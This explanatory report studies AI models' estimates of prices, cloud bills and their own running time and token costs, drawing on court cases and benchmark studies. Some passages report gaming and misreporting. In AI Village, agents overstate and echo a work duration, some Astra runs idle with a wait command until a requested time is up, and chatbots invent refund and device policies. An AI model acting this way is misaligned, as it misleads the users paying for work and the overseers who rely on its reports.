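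Another of Oga's findings, which doesn't depend on the span, is that none of the answers gave an amount above which the homeowner should question a contractor's quote. A homeowner with a quote for 1.8 million yen might learn what such work tends to involve, but would still have to decide alone whether the quote was too high. The models may have left out such limits because they lacked the data or because their makers trained them to be cautious, and the test can't show which.

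Oga did not compare any of the estimates with what homeowners paid, so their accuracy is unknown. Oga also runs a commercial renovation cost calculator, but left it out of the comparison of spans and published the questions, answers and scoring code.

### Who pays for a misquote

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a chatbot's costly misquote in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the refund.

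The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

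In its defence, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

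PYMNTS concludes that companies are liable for what their AI systems tell customers. This case alone does not support such a broad conclusion, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. PYMNTS's other main example never went to court. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and a co-founder publicly corrected it. Businesses can insure against such claims through a policy for losses caused by AI errors, which the insurance market Lloyd's of London launched in May 2025 and which is sold through the startup Armilla.

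Moffatt's claim succeeded because the seller's own chatbot gave the wrong information. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to a general assistant that misquotes another company's price, because the vendor didn't give the customer the wrong price. If Gemini quotes a team $3,600 for 25 seats and the vendor's page lists $6,000, the team will normally have to pay $6,000 or do without the software.

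## Estimating a cloud computing bill

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure rent out computers by the hour. Most publish their rates, but the bill also depends on how much the customer uses, so an assistant can quote every rate correctly and still get the total badly wrong.

*ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating what it costs to develop software with AI agents, treats the infrastructure part of the bill as a sum: the expected use of each resource times its unit price. *COALESCE* (2025) lists the usual resources, which include machine hours, storage and data transfer. Transfer often carries an egress fee, which the provider charges for moving data out of its network. For a job on rented machines, the sum is roughly

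bill = hourly rate × machines × hours + storage + data transfer.

Customers pay for the hours from when they start renting machines until they stop, including idle time. AWS's Pricing Calculator calculates the bill, but the user has to supply the usage estimates, as *Statically Inferring Usage Bounds for Infrastructure as Code* (2024) points out.

Some published figures cover only the cost of renting the machine. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) puts one test run of the model GPT-OSS-20B at 1.4 hours and €0.31, and notes that the price leaves out storage, network transfer, engineering time and overhead. If an assistant repeated the €0.31 without that note, the figure would look like the full cost.

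### Why the hourly rate varies

Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. *Cost-Efficient VM Selection for Cloud-Based LLM Inference with KV Cache Offloading* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) lists 14 AWS machines with GPUs, at rates from $0.379 to $40.96 an hour. These rates are for Northern Virginia on 4 February 2025. The region and date matter because providers can charge different rates in different regions and change their rates over time. Alibaba Cloud, for example, charges different rates by region for its Qwen models, according to *RealityBench* (2026).

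The rate also depends on what the customer commits to. On-demand machines require no commitment and cost the most. Reserved machines are cheaper because the customer agrees to pay for a long period, often a year or more. Spot machines are spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) puts reserved and spot prices at 0.3 to 0.7 times the on-demand price. Azure's on-demand rate for an Nvidia H100 GPU was $6.98 an hour, so 100 hours would cost $698 on demand, or between about $209 and $489 at 0.3 to 0.7 times that rate.

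The $6.98 rate is half of the $13.96 an hour that Azure charged for the machine in Patil's test, which holds two H100s. A customer who rents the whole machine and uses only one chip pays twice the quoted rate for that chip. Rounding can also raise the bill. Kim and colleagues round each job up to a whole hour, and under that rule a ten-minute job costs six times as much as its running time suggests.

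### A training job worked in full

Suppose a company wants to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 20 billion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) uses this figure for generating text. Training also requires calculating how to change each parameter, which takes about four more operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

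If the chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and the training program achieves 40% of it (the utilisation), the job takes about 303,000 seconds, or 84 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). At 20% utilisation, it takes 169 chip-hours. At 40%, eight chips could finish the job in about 10.5 hours for the same rent, provided that exchanging data between chips doesn't lower utilisation.

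*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a price of $3.49 an hour for an Nvidia H200, the rate the company Hyperbolic charged on 21 July 2026. At that price, the training costs $294 at 40% utilisation and $588 at 20%.

Suppose the program achieves 20% but an assistant assumes 40%. The assistant also uses an old price of $2.33, and the current price is 1.5 times as high.

| Mistake | Price per chip-hour | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Total | Estimate ratio |
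|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.49 | 20% | 169 | $588 | 1.00 |
| Price too low | $2.33 | 20% | 169 | $392 | 0.67 |
| Utilisation too high | $3.49 | 40% | 84 | $294 | 0.50 |
| Both | $2.33 | 40% | 84 | $196 | 0.33 |

Errors in the inputs multiply, so two moderate mistakes in the same direction produce a threefold underestimate.

Anyone can look up the price, but utilisation depends on the program, so a short trial run is the best way to find it. Leaving utilisation out causes large errors. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimated the time of 42 short computations from the chips' advertised peak speeds, and the estimates were 56% too low on average. Adding a correction learned from 106 other runs reduced the average error from 22.8 to 2.75 milliseconds.

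Even with the right utilisation, the company would pay for more than the training itself. The table below goes back to the 40% case and adds the rest of the bill for a machine with eight chips. (Apart from the $3.49, the added prices and quantities are invented.)

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 84.3 chip-hours × $3.49 | $294 |
| Setup and a failed first attempt | 8 chips × 3 hours × $3.49 | $84 |
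| Machine left on overnight after the run | 8 chips × 9 hours × $3.49 | $251 |
| Storage for a month | 500 GB × $0.10 | $50 |
| Moving data out | 200 GB × $0.09 | $18 |
| **Total** | | **$697** |

The total is more than twice the cost of the training, and the night of idle time accounts for most of the difference.

### What a self-hosted model costs under real traffic

Idle time matters even more for a model that has to be available all day. A company can rent GPUs and run a freely available model on them, which is called self-hosting, or it can pay a firm such as OpenAI for each token. To compare the two, it needs a cost per token for the rented chip:

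cost per million output tokens = hourly rate × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second).

Many estimates use the chip's top speed. Patil instead measured the speed at different levels of traffic, using three models on the Azure machine, each in two versions that store numbers at different precision. Patil tested each of the six versions at 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 requests a second, for a total of 42 runs. Every request had 512 input tokens and asked for 256 output tokens.

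These are the results for the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on one chip at $6.98 an hour:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Compared with full load | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 times | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 times | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 times | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.18 times | 0.11 seconds |
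| 50 | $0.32 | 1.02 times | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.00 times | 2.6 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 1.00 times | 3.7 seconds |

At one request a second, the chip produces about 255 tokens a second, though it could produce 6,238 with enough requests. The rent is about $5,100 for a 730-hour month either way. Someone who multiplied that month's roughly 670 million tokens by the full-load cost of $0.31 per million would expect a bill of about $209.

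Patil's rule in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* is that a token costs four times as much at 25% utilisation as at full load. Utilisation here means the server's output as a share of its highest measured output, so it can be near 100% even when the chip is far below its theoretical peak.

Many services also can't achieve the full-load cost, because users won't wait several seconds for an answer to begin. Patil required 99% of requests to receive the first token within 0.3 seconds and each later one within 0.05 seconds. Within these limits, Llama could handle 25 requests a second. Across the six combinations, the lowest cost that met the limits was 1.13 to 1.91 times the full-load cost.

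Patil found that traffic changed the cost per token by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3 for any single combination of model and hardware, and by 7 to 11.4 on an older chip, the A100. The abstract gives a wider range, from $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens on identical hardware, and attributes it to traffic. But the $0.21 is for a Qwen model on one chip at full load, and the $15.25 is for Mixtral on two chips at one request a second. A company with very little traffic could avoid most of the extra cost by sharing the chip or paying per token.

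Whether Llama is cheaper than a paid service depends on whether the second chip is in use. At one request a second, Llama costs $7.60 per million output tokens, less than the $12 Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the second chip sits unused, Llama's cost doubles to $15.20 and Gemini is cheaper. Gemini is also much more capable, so it would be better value at the same price.

### Why a lower token price can mean a higher bill

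Paying per token removes the problem of idle chips, but the number of tokens is still uncertain. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices of eight models with what they cost to run on nine sets of questions, on subjects such as competition mathematics and programming. A model's list price was the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens. In 55 of 252 comparisons between two models (22%), the one with the lower list price cost more to run.

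The main reason is hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. On one question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 output tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash's price was $3 per million, but it produced 12,335 tokens, almost all of them reasoning, which cost 3.7 cents. Both answers were correct. When the researchers removed the cost of reasoning from all the models, the number of reversals fell by 70%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs with reasoning switched on.

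Over all nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527, although Gemini's list price was 78% lower. Most of Gemini's cost came from a few sets. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, for example, it cost $219, compared with $35 for GPT-5.2. Gemini was cheaper on five of the nine sets, so a customer with different questions could find it cheaper overall.

The 22% needs careful interpretation because 25 of the 55 reversals involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran with its extended reasoning switched off. In the most extreme of these, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku. Another 16 reversals came from two pairs of models whose list prices were within about 12% of each other. The other 14 were between models that both used reasoning and had clearly different list prices. In a revised version from May 2026, Chen and colleagues used 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents,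 and found reversals in 32% of comparisons.

The cost of answering a single question is hard to predict, even for one model. Chen and colleagues asked three models the same AIME questions six times each. On average, the longest reasoning for a question was 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and in the worst case it was 9.7 times. Predicting cost from the length of the question was hardly more accurate than always guessing the average.

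A few expensive calls can also make up much of the bill. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME five times each at high effort. The median call cost 4.2 cents, but the average was 8.0 cents and the most expensive call cost 59 cents. Someone who budgeted for 150 calls at the median cost would have expected to pay $6.25 but paid $12.04.

Chen and colleagues did not relate cost to correctness, which matters if a wrong answer means paying again. Moon does so by dividing the total cost by the number of correct answers. By this measure, a correct answer cost 8.7 cents from Sonnet 5 at high effort, 2.5 cents from GPT-5.6 Terra and 21.6 cents from Claude Fable 5, the only one to get every problem right.

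### Direct tests of models

No published test appears to measure how accurately assistants quote cloud providers' hourly rates or predict a customer's whole bill. *FinOps Agent* (Vo, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2025) tested an IBM agent on reducing the cost of IT infrastructure, which is a different skill from knowing a current price. The tests of software subscriptions by CostBench and Toolradar are closer, but a cloud rate has more conditions than a monthly subscription.

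Molakalapalli and colleagues directly tested how well AI models predict running time. They built a benchmark called PreRun from 801 training runs and 1,884 runs of already trained models, all on a university's GPUs. They also timed 64 text-generation set-ups under uniform conditions. They described each job to Claude Opus 5.5 and two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-120B, and asked how long it would take, without giving the models any tools.

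The open models did very badly on text generation. On 16 set-ups held back for the final test, Qwen's estimates were 99% too low on average and GPT-OSS's were 90% too low. Neither model came within a factor of two on any of them. On a shared cluster, such an estimate could lead a user to request too little time, and the system might stop the job early.

Calculating from peak speed would produce errors of this size, although the test doesn't show how the models reached their answers. In one set-up, a model with half a billion parameters read 512 tokens and wrote up to 64 more on an A100. That takes about 5.8 × 10^11 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. Kim and colleagues list the A100's peak as 19.49 trillion operations a second. The job would take 0.03 seconds at that speed, but it took 1.2 seconds, about 40 times as long. The model writes its tokens one at a time, and the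 chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

Claude did much better. The table compares its average percentage error with that of the best statistical method, which the researchers had fitted to earlier runs.

| Job | Cases | Claude, no examples | Claude, five examples | Best statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with custom programs | 121 | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Training with Hugging Face's Trainer software | 45 | 41% | 20% | 28% |
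| One pass through a model | 159 | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Complete text generation | 16 | 19% | 8% | 5% |

With no examples, 93% of Claude's estimates for the custom training programs were within a factor of two. For part of the text-generation work of encoder–decoder models, a type often used for translation, only 22% of its estimates were that close. Giving Claude five examples of similar jobs with their measured times raised that share to 100%. Examples usually helped, but they made the estimates for custom training programs worse, and the researchers could not establish why.

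The comparison between the language models was uneven because Claude could reason at medium effort, while Qwen's reasoning was off and GPT-OSS's was set to low. All the training runs used a single GPU on one cluster, so Claude may be less accurate on a job like the eight-chip example, where the chips have to exchange data.

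## Coding agents' predictions of their own running time

A coding agent's forecast of its own running time differs from a forecast for a training job because the agent spends much of its running time reasoning and writing. In March 2026, Garikaparthi tested such forecasts on 68 short tasks, ranging from writing a "hello world" program to summarising technical documents. The models first predicted how many seconds they would need, and Garikaparthi then gave them the task and timed the response. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, while two small open models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, ran on A100 GPUs.

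| Model | Median estimate ratio | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.03 |

Only the two OpenAI models overestimated by the four to seven times that the paper's abstract gives as the general result. The small models usually underestimated, although a few forecasts that were far too long raised their ordinary average ratios of predicted to actual time above 1. OLMo's forecasts also varied less than the actual times did, with a ratio of 1.79 on easy tasks and 0.39 on very hard ones.

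GPT-5's median ratio of predicted to actual running time was 7.8 at minimal reasoning effort and 3.8 at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer running times, which happened to be closer to the model's long forecasts. Qwen also took longer to answer with its optional reasoning turned on, but its forecasts were already too short, so its median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

Garikaparthi also told GPT-5 how far off one of its forecasts had been. Its average ratio was 13.2 on five tasks before this feedback and 2.3 on five others afterwards. Because the tasks were different, the feedback may account for only part of the improvement.

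### Which of two tasks takes longer

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. When the pairs were random, the models picked the longer task nearly every time, but many of these pairs were easy because one task took two to four times as long as the other.

Garikaparthi therefore chose 26 pairs of tasks that were harder to compare. In 11 of them, the task that sounded more difficult finished sooner. For example, programming a small store for recently used data took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle that seemed easier took 10.1 seconds. GPT-5 correctly predicted which task would finish sooner in only 2 of these 11 pairs. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges running time by how difficult a task sounds.

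GPT-5 got 2 right, and the other three models got 5 or 6. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four people guessing this way would do that badly is about 12%. If GPT-5 had got two more right, its score would have been unremarkable, since coin tosses give 4 or fewer right answers 27% of the time.

Four of the 11 pairs were also nearly ties, with average times less than a second apart. In one of those four, the harder-sounding task counted as the faster one because it was faster in most of the six trial runs, even though its average time was slightly longer (3.85 seconds against 3.72). GPT-5 may well judge by apparent difficulty, but these 11 pairs are weak evidence for it.

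### Longer jobs with tools

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six jobs that required tools, such as building a web page and debugging a project. The paper describes their time estimates as 5 to 10 times off. That is true of GPT-5 on five of the jobs, which it overestimated by 5.9 to 9.5 times, but it overestimated the sixth by 26 times.

This doesn't fit GPT-4o. Its forecasts were 11 and 15 times the actual time on two jobs that ended within 12 seconds, but between 0.4 and 2 times the actual time on the other four. Those four runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute limit stopped them. GPT-4o completed only two of the six jobs, so most of its running times are how long it took to fail.

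The AgentTime project tested longer tasks in the products that programmers use, and published its first results in August 2026 in the post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*. The researchers took 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, software repairs, office work and reproducing research papers. They removed the benchmarks' time limits and timed Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

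Fable's forecasts were about 3 times too long and Sol's about 7 times. Among runs that scored at least 95%, the post reports overestimates of 3.1 times for Fable (124 tasks) and 9.9 times for Sol (136 tasks), so the forecasts didn't look too long just because the agents gave up early.

In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published results for Sol and two newer models on a revised set of 222 tasks. Each agent made its forecast in one session and did the task in another.

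| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio (geometric mean) | Typical miss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |

The slopes are close to 1, so these forecasts show little compression, but individual forecasts were still poor. Fable's average ratio is near 1 partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Its forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.6, so a job it expects to take 30 minutes could easily take 12 minutes or 78.

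Fable's average ratio fell from about 3 in August, with Fable 5, to 1.3 in October, with Fable 5.1. Sol's ratio also fell by a factor of about 2.3, from about 7 to 3, although Sol was the same model both times. Changes to the test could therefore explain all of Fable's improvement. For example, questions from two question-and-answer benchmarks made up a third of the August tasks but less than a quarter of the October ones, and the August forecasts were worst on short tasks.

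People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. These agents usually overestimate their running time, though they underestimate how many more tokens they will need, as Lin, Wang and colleagues found in *BAGEN* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of running-time forecasts by Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

### A guess of an hour and a half

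An earlier AgentTime experiment shows how an agent's forecasts can look accurate by luck. It used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation and must write a program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had to begin their output with a forecast of their running time in minutes and then do the work.

| | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
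|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average running time | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Ratio | 1.16 | 4.12 |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both models predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus's forecasts appear much more accurate because its runs happened to last about that long, 85 minutes on average. If the runs had taken half as long, with the same forecasts, the ratio of predicted to actual time would have been 2.3.

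Opus's forecasts increased too little with running time. Its runs lasted between 10 and 177 minutes, so the longest took nearly 18 times as long as the shortest, but at a slope of 0.24, the forecast for the longest would be only about twice the forecast for the shortest. When Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

The researchers tested whether Opus 5 and Sol would forecast better if they knew more about the task. In one condition the agents saw only the task's text, in a second they also saw the documentation, and in a third they could also try out the program before answering. The extra information did not consistently reduce the errors, and it led Sol to predict longer times.

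One reason may be that running time depends on when the agent decides to stop. Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes regardless of the task, while Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and passed more of the tests (97% against 82%). To forecast its running time well, Sol would have had to account for its habit of stopping early, which documentation about the task would not include.

The harness also affects running time. According to the August post, Fable and Sol gave about the same forecasts in Claude Code as in Codex. But in a later experiment in which users' prompts asked for a set working time, Fable 5.1 typically ran 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code on the same tasks, so a forecast that ignores the harness can't be accurate in both. A different provider served the Codex runs, which may explain part of the gap.

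### Do models repeat human durations?

A popular explanation for the overestimates is that models have learned how long work takes people. *coding agents sense of time*, a 2026 essay on Martin Monperrus's website, points out that the blog posts, project plans and textbooks in the training data describe human work. In one of the essay's examples, Claude Code estimated that a feature would take three to four weeks, then finished it in eleven minutes. In another, from the website Stark Insider, it estimated six to eight hours of coding and finished in about ten minutes.

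The errors in these stories are much larger than AgentTime's averages, probably because people write about the most surprising cases. A plan may also leave out who will do the work. An estimate of three to four weeks could be reasonable for a human team, even if it is useless to a user about to start the agent.

To test the explanation that the models simply repeat human durations, the AgentTime researchers asked Fable 5 and Sol, in 4,100 fresh sessions, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". If the explanation is right, all three questions should get similar answers.

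Fable estimated that a human would take about four times as long as Fable itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long as Sol itself. Both models also expected to be slightly faster than another frontier agent. Replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed the estimates by only about 10%, so small differences in wording can't explain the gap between the human and self estimates.

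The models may still start from the time a human would take and reduce it too little. In the August results, Sol's forecasts of its own running time were about 7 times too long. Its estimates of human time were three times those forecasts, or roughly 20 times its actual running time. If those human estimates were about right, Sol needed to divide them by 20 but divided them by only 3. By the same calculation, Fable needed to divide by 12 but divided by only 4.

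Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. In an extreme case, Fable estimated that rewriting LuaJIT, a fast system for running Lua programs, would take it 480 minutes and a human 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work. The models sometimes named the person who originally wrote a program, so some of their human estimates may have been based on the program's known history.

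This version of the explanation fits the large errors on short tasks, but the wording test can't confirm it because the researchers didn't measure how long people took. It also doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted an hour and a half for most ProgramBench tasks, which could take a person days. The August post suggests another cause, which is that models underestimate how fast they write.

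### What a model cannot observe

A model's running time is roughly

running time = tokens written × seconds per token + time spent waiting for tools.

The model isn't given any of these quantities before it starts. It may be able to estimate the number of tokens from the task, but the seconds per token depend on the hardware, the number of other users and the provider's settings. Some providers offer the same model at more than one speed. In Garikaparthi's example, writing 200 tokens of code takes 4 seconds on an A100, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer's GPU. The prompt is the same in all three cases and contains no information about the speed.

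In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can at least connect an answer's length with the time it took to write. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair took longer to write. The prompt stated that the same model had written both answers at a constant speed, so the longer one always took more time.

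The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when the prompt also gave the token counts. Models can therefore use length to rank durations when the speed is constant. Converting 200 tokens into seconds would also require the speed, and this test didn't include estimates in seconds.

### Remembering how long a job took

In Garikaparthi's test, models without timestamps also gave poor estimates of how long a job had taken after they finished it. This should be easier than forecasting the time, because the model can see much of what it wrote. GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for answers that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for answers that took 19. After the four agent runs of about ten minutes, GPT-4o's estimates ranged from about 6 to 31 seconds.

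The AgentTime researchers studied where a good answer comes from by removing information step by step. They made copies of each finished session, so that every question started from the same point, and asked how long the task had taken. The August post describes these results:

| What the model had | Accuracy of its answer |
|---|---|
| The session, its usual tools and a tool that reports elapsed time | Almost always right |
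| The session and its usual tools | A few per cent off |
| The session without tools | Slightly worse |
| A copy of the transcript, outside the harness | Clearly worse |
| The same copy with timestamps and other mentions of time deleted | About twice the error |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated the test in October with 23 tasks and two answers per task under each condition. This time, removing the tools and the harness made little difference, but deleting the time cues made the predictions much less accurate. Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.4, and Fable 5.1's and Astra's rose to about 2.6.

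Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from ten short science questions. Without those questions, the typical misses with no time cues were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. In 29 of its 46 answers, Astra gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Giving no number is reasonable without time cues, but Astra's typical miss therefore includes many guesses it made only when asked again.

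Agents' transcripts normally contain many clues to how much time has passed. A test program may report "Finished in 2.34s", and file listings show when the agent created each file. An agent can work out the elapsed time by comparing an early timestamp with a late one, and the researchers found that many agents searched their own transcripts for such clues.

The length of a run's transcript also indicates roughly how long the run took. Over 200 runs in Claude Code, the number of events in the transcript had a log correlation of 0.91 with running time, compared with 0.86 for the estimates the agents gave afterwards. In Codex, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. To find out which of several runs took longest, counting events would work slightly better than asking the agent, and using the harness's timestamps would work better still.

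Agents can also pick up a wrong duration from each other. The August post examined AI Village, a project in which several AI agents work together on computers. Once one agent had stated a time, the next agent's estimate was within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases without that influence. In one exchange, an agent claimed more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it. Agreement between agents is weak evidence that a duration is right unless each has checked a clock.

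### Asking an agent to work for a set time

A user can tell the agent how long to work instead of relying on its forecast. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this for all 222 tasks, requesting three different durations for each. Across all tasks, the requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Every agent could check a clock.

Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Astra's typical miss was 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. Keeping to a requested time is easier than forecasting one because the agent can check the time and stop, whereas to make a forecast it must estimate the amount of work in advance.

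Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it ran only 1.9 times as long, compared with 12 times for Astra. In one Codex run, a user asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. It had counted time from that first check because it had no way to detect the ten minutes before it.

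An agent may run for the requested time without doing much extra work. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait until the time was up. In nearly two-thirds of tasks, requesting the longest run produced the same score as requesting the shortest, although the requested time was typically 16 times as long. Paying for a longer run is most worthwhile on open-ended work, where the agent can keep improving the result.

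Garikaparthi attributes poor time estimates to the models' architecture and argues that timestamps alone won't fix them. Astra's results suggest that training can help a lot once a model has a clock, since Fable also had one but used it poorly. *Timely Machine* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training helps. Existing models in its tests did not adapt their reasoning to a time budget, but a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, learned to do so. Adding a clock to a product may therefore help some models much more than others, and even a model that uses a clock well can misjudge in advance how long a job will take.

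## Agents' predictions of their own token costs

A customer who pays by the token pays for everything an agent reads and writes, however long the job takes. Most of those tokens are ones the agent reads, because a language model keeps no memory between calls. At every step, the harness sends it the whole record of the job so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its commands, and the provider bills all of this as input each time.

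Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. At each step it writes 500 tokens, mostly commands, and gets back 2,500 tokens of results, so the record grows by 3,000 tokens a step. (These figures are invented.)

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total billed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 500 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 500 | 40,500 |
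| 4 | 19,000 | 500 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 500 | 82,500 |
| 6 | 25,000 | 500 | 108,000 |
| 7 | 28,000 | 500 | 136,500 |
| 8 | 31,000 | 500 | 168,000 |
| 9 | 34,000 | 500 | 202,500 |
| 10 | 37,000 | 500 | 240,000 |

By the end, the record contains 40,000 tokens, but the customer has paid for 240,000 because the agent read the oldest parts ten times. Input makes up 98% of the total. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share for real jobs, with input making up 99% of the tokens that GPT-5.4 used on a set of software repairs.

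In general, an agent that starts with L tokens, adds g tokens at each step and takes n steps reads

input = n × L + g × n(n − 1)/2.

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the agent in the example needs 20 steps instead of 10, its input rises from 235,000 tokens to 770,000. A forecast that is off by a factor of two on steps is then off by a factor of more than three on input tokens.

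Providers reduce the cost of rereading by caching, which means storing the processed record and charging less to reuse it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5's prices as $1.25 per million new input tokens, $0.125 per million cached ones and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the ten steps cost 34 cents without caching and 12 cents if the cache works every time. Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the number of steps. Fifty such steps would cost 95 cents, nearly eight times as much as ten, and more than half of that would pay for rereading.

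### Forecasts made before the work starts

In April 2026, Bai and colleagues published a test of whether agents can predict their own token costs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and ran each of eight models four times on every problem in the OpenHands harness. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now about a year old.

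The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model uses to answer a single question about code. For Sonnet 4.5, the only model whose costs the researchers broke down in detail, rereading cached text was the largest expense at every stage, from planning to the final check.

According to the abstract, runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. That figure is an extreme, and the paper doesn't specify whether the same model made both runs. On average, the most expensive of a model's four attempts at a problem used only about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. If the costs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), two attempts picked at random would typically differ by a factor of about 1.5. The cost of the last run is therefore a useful guide to the cost of the next one with the same task and model.

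Token use varies much more between different jobs. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, and human judgements of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the problems that experts thought a developer could fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

Each agent could look through the project's files and run its tests, but instead of fixing the problem, it had to predict how many input and output tokens the whole job would take. Each model made three forecasts per problem.

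The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens. For input tokens, which make up most of the bill, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi K2. A correlation of 0.39 means that a straight line fitted to the predictions would account for about 15% of the variation in actual use. Even an ideal forecaster would miss some of the variation, because repeated runs differ by chance.

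All eight models also underestimated both input and output tokens. The gap was largest for input tokens, where predictions stayed within a fairly narrow range while actual use rose into the millions.

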